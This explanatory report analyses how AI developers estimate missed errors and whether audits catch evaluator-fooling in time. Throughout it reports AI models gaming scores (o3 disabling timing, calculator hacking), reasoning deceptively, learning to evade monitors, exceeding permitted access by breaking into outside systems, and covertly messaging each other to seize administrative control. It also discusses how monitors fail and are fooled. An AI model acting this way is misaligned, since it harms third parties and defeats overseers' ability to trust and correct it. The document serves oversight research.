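In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The errors in the first version were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system caught 71 of the new errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

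Litvak suggests using these catch rates to estimate how common each kind of error is in real papers. If systems catch only 10% of one kind, the true number should be about ten times what they find. This doesn't work for kinds that no system catches, because finding zero is compatible with any number of errors. It also doesn't work for kinds that nobody has thought of, because the developer can't plant them to measure a catch rate.

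Planting known errors and having people review what a checker flags makes it possible to estimate both its false alarms and the mistakes it misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and the researchers confirmed 83.2% of them. The checker also caught 60% of 90 errors that they had planted in other papers. Dividing the roughly 263 confirmed mistakes by 0.60 suggests that the 60 papers contain about 440, assuming the checker catches real mistakes as often as planted ones.

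Mixing known-good outputs into a review measures how often reviewers wrongly reject good work. When METR asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, it included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without saying which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were close calls.

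METR corrects for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept bad patches. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected rate would be (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 41%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is about 53% to 81%, which would put the corrected rate between 42% and 64%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

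### Estimating what two detectors both miss

Capture-recapture estimates missed errors from real cases instead of planted ones. Suppose a biologist marks 10 turtles in a lake and later catches 15, of which five have marks. Since a third of the second catch is marked, the 10 marked turtles are probably about a third of the population, so the lake has about 30 turtles. For errors, the two catches are the cases that two detectors find:

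estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

When METR looked for reward hacking by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways, the monitor found four cases and the high-score check found three, including two that the monitor also found. The formula gives the earlier estimate of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR found. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths are missing from both official and church records. The estimate is the number found only in the first source times the number found only in the second, divided by the number found in both. For METR, this gives 2 × 1 / 2 = 1 missed case.

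Such small counts support almost no conclusion about the total. If the monitor had missed one of the two shared cases, the estimate would be 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If the high-score check had found one more of the monitor's cases, it would be 4 × 4 / 3 ≈ 5.3. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that reduces bias in small samples, and with METR's counts it gives 5.7 cases, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 7.7. The lower end is below the five cases METR had already confirmed, so the interval is unreliable here. An exact calculation gives a much higher upper limit, because even if there were 26 cases, two methods working independently would share at least two of them about 5% of the time.

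The methods are unlikely to be independent, because some cases are harder for any method to find. Suppose a model cheats in 20 runs, 10 blatantly and 10 subtly. Each method catches 60% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, independently within each group.

| | Real cases | Found by monitor | Found by score check | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Subtle | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
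| Total | 20 | 7 | 7 | 3.7 |

The estimate is 7 × 7 / 3.7, or about 13, although there are 20 cases. It is too low because both methods mostly find blatant cases, so they overlap more than independent methods would. If neither method could find any subtle cases, the estimate would be 10 no matter how many subtle cases there were.

METR's high-score check can't find cheating attempts that failed to raise the score. If the monitor's two extra cases were failed attempts, the two methods overlap only on successful ones, and the estimated total of those is 2 × 3 / 2 = 3. We then couldn't estimate the number of failed attempts from the overlap, since only the monitor could find them.

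Litvak's planted errors show how large the effect of shared blind spots can be. All 11 systems in the comparison missed the same seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently at their individual rates, they would all have missed the same error only about once in 6,500 errors. Kim and colleagues found 21% overlap among AI reviewers, compared with 3% among human reviewers. Because all the reviewers read the same papers, capture-recapture would give a far lower total from two AI reviewers than from two human ones.

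The two detectors' counts can't show whether the detectors are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources, although it identified only one study that did. Researchers studying deaths in Bohol found that two official sources of death records depended heavily on each other, so they merged the two before comparing them with church records. A developer with two monitors built on similar AI models could likewise treat them as a single detector.

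A random sample of runs that specialists read in full makes a good third detector, because a run's chance of selection doesn't depend on how subtle the cheating is. Among the cases the specialists confirm, the share that the monitor also caught is a fair estimate of its catch rate for cheating that specialists can recognize. But if cheating is as rare as it was across METR's software tasks, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about seven cases.

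## Would small audits reveal evaluator-fooling in time?

Evaluator-fooling occurs when a model wins approval by making bad work look good to the person or system judging it. Developers can't detect this from the cheap labels, because the model has learned to score well on them. A small audit with gold labels can reveal the problem, but this is useful only if it happens before most of the harm is done.

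### The argument that they would

The optimistic argument depends on five premises:

- Harm grows with the frequency of the errors.
- Developers draw their audits from what they have actually deployed.
- Experts can recognize the bad output when they look closely.
- The pattern of errors changes slowly compared with the audit cycle.
- Someone acts on the result.

If harm grows with frequency, an error too rare to appear in a sample is also too rare to do much damage. Suppose each hidden error costs $10 and 3,000 random checks find none. The hidden error rate is then probably below 0.1%, so a model that produces a million outputs a week causes less than about $10,000 of harm a week. This estimate fails when a few errors cost far more than the rest, like the wrong tax forms in the earlier example. Still, some serious misbehavior is frequent enough for a small audit to find. Rogero reports that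 the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts severe. At that rate, a random sample of 149 transcripts has a 95% chance of including a severe case.

Auditing deployed outputs makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from standard test suites and from real ChatGPT use, and asked it which were tests. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. However, the traffic a developer can study may leave out a great deal. Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI, but their main analysis excluded Enterprise accounts, traffic from other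 companies' software, the coding agent Codex, employees' conversations, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their audit gives no upper bound on the error rate in the excluded traffic, which probably includes much of the work where mistakes are expensive.

METR's experience in 2025 supports the premise that experts can recognize bad work. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program disabled part of the timing and looked up the answer the scorer had already computed, so it seemed to take almost no time. o3 usually described such tricks openly, and the programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR considers it good that the cheating was so obvious, because that makes it an easily noticed sign of worse problems.

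METR doesn't expect recognition to stay this easy. Telling a clever optimization from a cheat sometimes took familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code, and METR warns that it might lose confidence in its manual reviews. A model's own explanations can also mislead careful reviewers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during simulated hacking exercises, and attributes this mainly to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The reviewers had recognized the break-ins as harmful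 from the start and were wrong only in their explanation. An expert checking an ordinary answer has no such clear sign of harm, so a misleading explanation could do more damage.

Some evidence suggests that error patterns change slowly. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior and found that GPT-5.4 showed many of them about as often as the previous model did. Forecasts that assumed no change were no worse overall than those from their much more elaborate method. But rates also varied during the life of a single model, often by more than they changed between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Training can also change how many errors raters miss.

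Developers may often replace a model before a small audit catches its hidden errors. The four OpenAI models that Williams and colleagues studied span about seven months, from August 2025 to March 2026. If one output in a thousand contains a hidden error, a developer who checks 100 of a million outputs each week also needs about seven months for a 95% chance of checking at least one such output.

Developers have a reason to act on what they find, since cheating hurts their users and eventually their revenue. They can also act quickly, as Anthropic did when it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. But METR warns against the obvious fix of penalizing a model in training whenever an AI monitor catches it cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs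 involve cheating, and specialists can recognize all of it. If training eliminates half of the cheating and makes the other half unrecognizable to them, the audited rate falls to zero while the true rate falls only to 0.5%.

METR cites experiments in which models learned to evade the monitor under strong training pressure, but would like to see more of them. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring, then closing them instead of punishing the model. It also advises developers to check more carefully if obvious cheating disappears, although a clean audit would normally be a reason to check less.

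### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's language model alignment team, drew a distinction in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) that helps show when the optimistic argument works. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behavior over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain matters.

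In that setting, the developer doesn't have to anticipate difficult inputs. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the developer keeps retraining it on the decisions that actually arise, and it adapts. Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to be at most a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Here T is the number of decisions the system makes. ρ is the most that any one decision can change the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterward. k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on a given decision. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero as T grows.

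A long latency makes this limit much weaker. The worst possible loss is ρ × T, and ignoring the constant, the limit improves on that only once T exceeds k². A developer who can retrain within 1,000 decisions reaches that point after a million decisions, while one who needs a million decisions to retrain reaches it after a trillion.

Christiano assumes that the developer already has a good objective to train on. In an interview with Filan (2021), he says he focuses on finding such an objective and ignores "high stakes decisions, or fast acting catastrophes". The developer in the running example has only cheap labels and an audit to correct them, so the delay must include the time the audit takes to uncover a new kind of error. As calculated earlier, checking one output in 10,000 lets about 30,000 hidden errors through before the audit probably catches one. Those errors cost $300,000 if each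 costs $10, but $150 million if each is a wrong tax form that costs $5,000. The same audit can therefore be fast enough for one kind of error and far too slow for another.

Low-stakes settings aren't necessarily safe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. Things could still go wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. This is an objection to the premise about experts, because more gold labels don't help if specialists would approve each small step even after a long review.

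### The argument that they would not

The pessimistic argument applies mostly to high-stakes settings. If harmful cases are rare, concentrated in unusual, high-stakes inputs, and only recently created by training, an audit designed to measure an average would find nothing until after the harm.

Evaluator-fooling can be rare. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and found it in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. At that rate, a random audit of 1,000 responses would contain no cases about 70% of the time. But a developer doesn't have to rely on gold labels alone. An AI grader can read hundreds of thousands of responses, which is how OpenAI measures calculator hacking. Rarity is therefore a serious problem mainly for errors that also fool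 the grader.

Some of the evidence for clustering comes from Anthropic experiments, described by Rogero, in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. If casual chats make up most of a developer's traffic, a random audit would show a large improvement while the behavior persisted in the tasks where it could do the most harm. But a developer can usually tell complex tasks from casual chats and sample the complex tasks more heavily.

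Gold labels from an earlier model contain no examples of errors that first appear in a new one. But the developer decides when to train and release the new model, so it can look for these errors before anyone uses it. To test an unreleased model on realistic inputs, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then search the replies for misbehavior.

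Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before. But the forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

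Long tasks are harder to simulate because an agent's actions depend on files and services that change as it works. For these tasks, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the agent's tool responses. When that model had access to resources including the original session, the code and past tool responses, a third model trying to identify the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but a transcript can look realistic without containing the rare circumstances that lead to a serious failure.

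### Aiming audits at high-stakes inputs

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is that developers can often identify high-stakes inputs in advance, such as requests about tax or medicine and commands that delete data. In the earlier example, tax forms were 2,000 of a million outputs. If the model produces that many each week, checking every form before the user receives it takes 1,000 hours, or about 25 specialists working full time. This is expensive, but a random check of even 3% of all outputs would cost far more and miss most of the wrong forms.

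The developer still has to find the tax forms. If the program that identifies them misses 5%, then 100 forms a week go out unchecked. With half of them wrong, users lose $250,000 a week. A random audit of the outputs the program classed as ordinary would need about 60,000 checks to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 50 wrong forms. The developer would do better to improve the program, for example by testing it on known tax forms.

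Some high-stakes situations are hard to list in advance because nobody has thought of them. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. After the incidents, it built one. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. At the 80% rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem, if someone had thought of the test. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real situations because the test was itself a simulation.

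### What developers have reported

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled uniformly from the traffic they were allowed to use. Before looking at the results, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, and the audit found none. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind they knew of across the GPT-5 models they studied. Their automated audit would have found it before GPT-5.1 was released, but they ran this test afterward. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior.

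AI graders supplied all these verdicts, so they aren't gold labels. Ruling out a rate of 0.003% with gold labels would take about 100,000 checks that found no errors, or 25 years of a specialist's time. The same caution applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, which reports the model's test results. It estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. A large sample can justify that precision, but if the graders missed 20% of violations, the true figure would be about 58 per 100,000.

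According to OpenAI figures relayed by AEI, a think tank, a monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of deception found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The monitor was correct in 81% of the cases it flagged and caught 84% of all deceptive cases. GPT-5 Thinking's lower rate could mean that it deceives less or that its reasoning reveals less. We can tell which from the 84% catch rate only if it holds for both models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own graders, which often depend on a model's reasoning to reveal its intent.

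Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. The review missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged.

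Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used a similar approach on a much smaller scale. According to Rogero, Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

| Audit | Outputs covered | How the developer chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations | Uniform sample of eligible ChatGPT traffic | One new kind of misbehavior, in retrospect |
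| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs | Cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access | Three incidents |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million transcripts | Very broad collection, then a filter for signs of internet access | The same three incidents and the fourth, and no others as severe |
| Cursor, as reported by Rogero | 731 runs | Attempts at one coding benchmark | 63% of successful runs had retrieved a known solution |

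AI models did most of the screening in these audits, and only Williams and colleagues used a random sample of normal traffic. Anthropic's larger scan found all four known incidents again, but four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47%. Even that figure may be too high, because the people who designed the scan already knew what the four incidents looked like. The scan would also have missed any misbehavior that left no sign of internet access.

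### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were unauthorized actions, not feedback errors. No rater approved a break-in, so the incidents can't show how often cheap labels miss bad work, but they do provide a limited test of how long rare failures can go unnoticed.

Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal software management systems for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. Soon afterward, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The dates of that attack come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on it.

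| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models exploit an internal system | Over two months, until early July | Early July | The system crashed |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | July 24 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
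| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August or September | Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR |

Routine sampling didn't uncover any of the four incidents. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found its first three incidents the day after it started looking, although the earliest dated from April. The evidence was already in its records, but the discovery was delayed because nobody had searched them.

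A random audit would probably have missed the incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. A sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required about 55,000 runs. Searching for signs of internet access was far more efficient, but the first search covered an incomplete list of transcripts, and the January incident went undetected for at least about another week.

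Detecting the Hugging Face attack would have been easy, but there was little time to do it. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, so a random sample of five agents' transcripts would have included a participant about 99% of the time. The attack lasted only about three days, so a weekly audit could easily have come too late. Christiano sets aside fast-acting failures like this one, and preventing them takes a check that can block an action as it happens.

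Anthropic tested several such checks on its incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. In that incident, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Of these incidents, this is the closest to evaluator-fooling, whether or not the model was trying to mislead anyone. A specialist who read the same reasoning without checking the evidence could have made the same mistake.

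The OpenAI case shows that a quick fix can achieve little. After the crash, the company revoked the models' administrative access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Rogero reports that within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed shortly afterward. The fix addressed the loopholes but not the models' tendency to look for them.

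These four cases are a biased sample, since failures that monitoring catches early rarely become public incidents and undiscovered failures can't appear on the list. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior. The quality of the monitoring varied, and a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR also concluded that agents at the time could not have hidden a large unauthorized operation from an active investigation by the company, which is reassuring only if the company has some reason to investigate. It expected such operations to become harder to stop within months.
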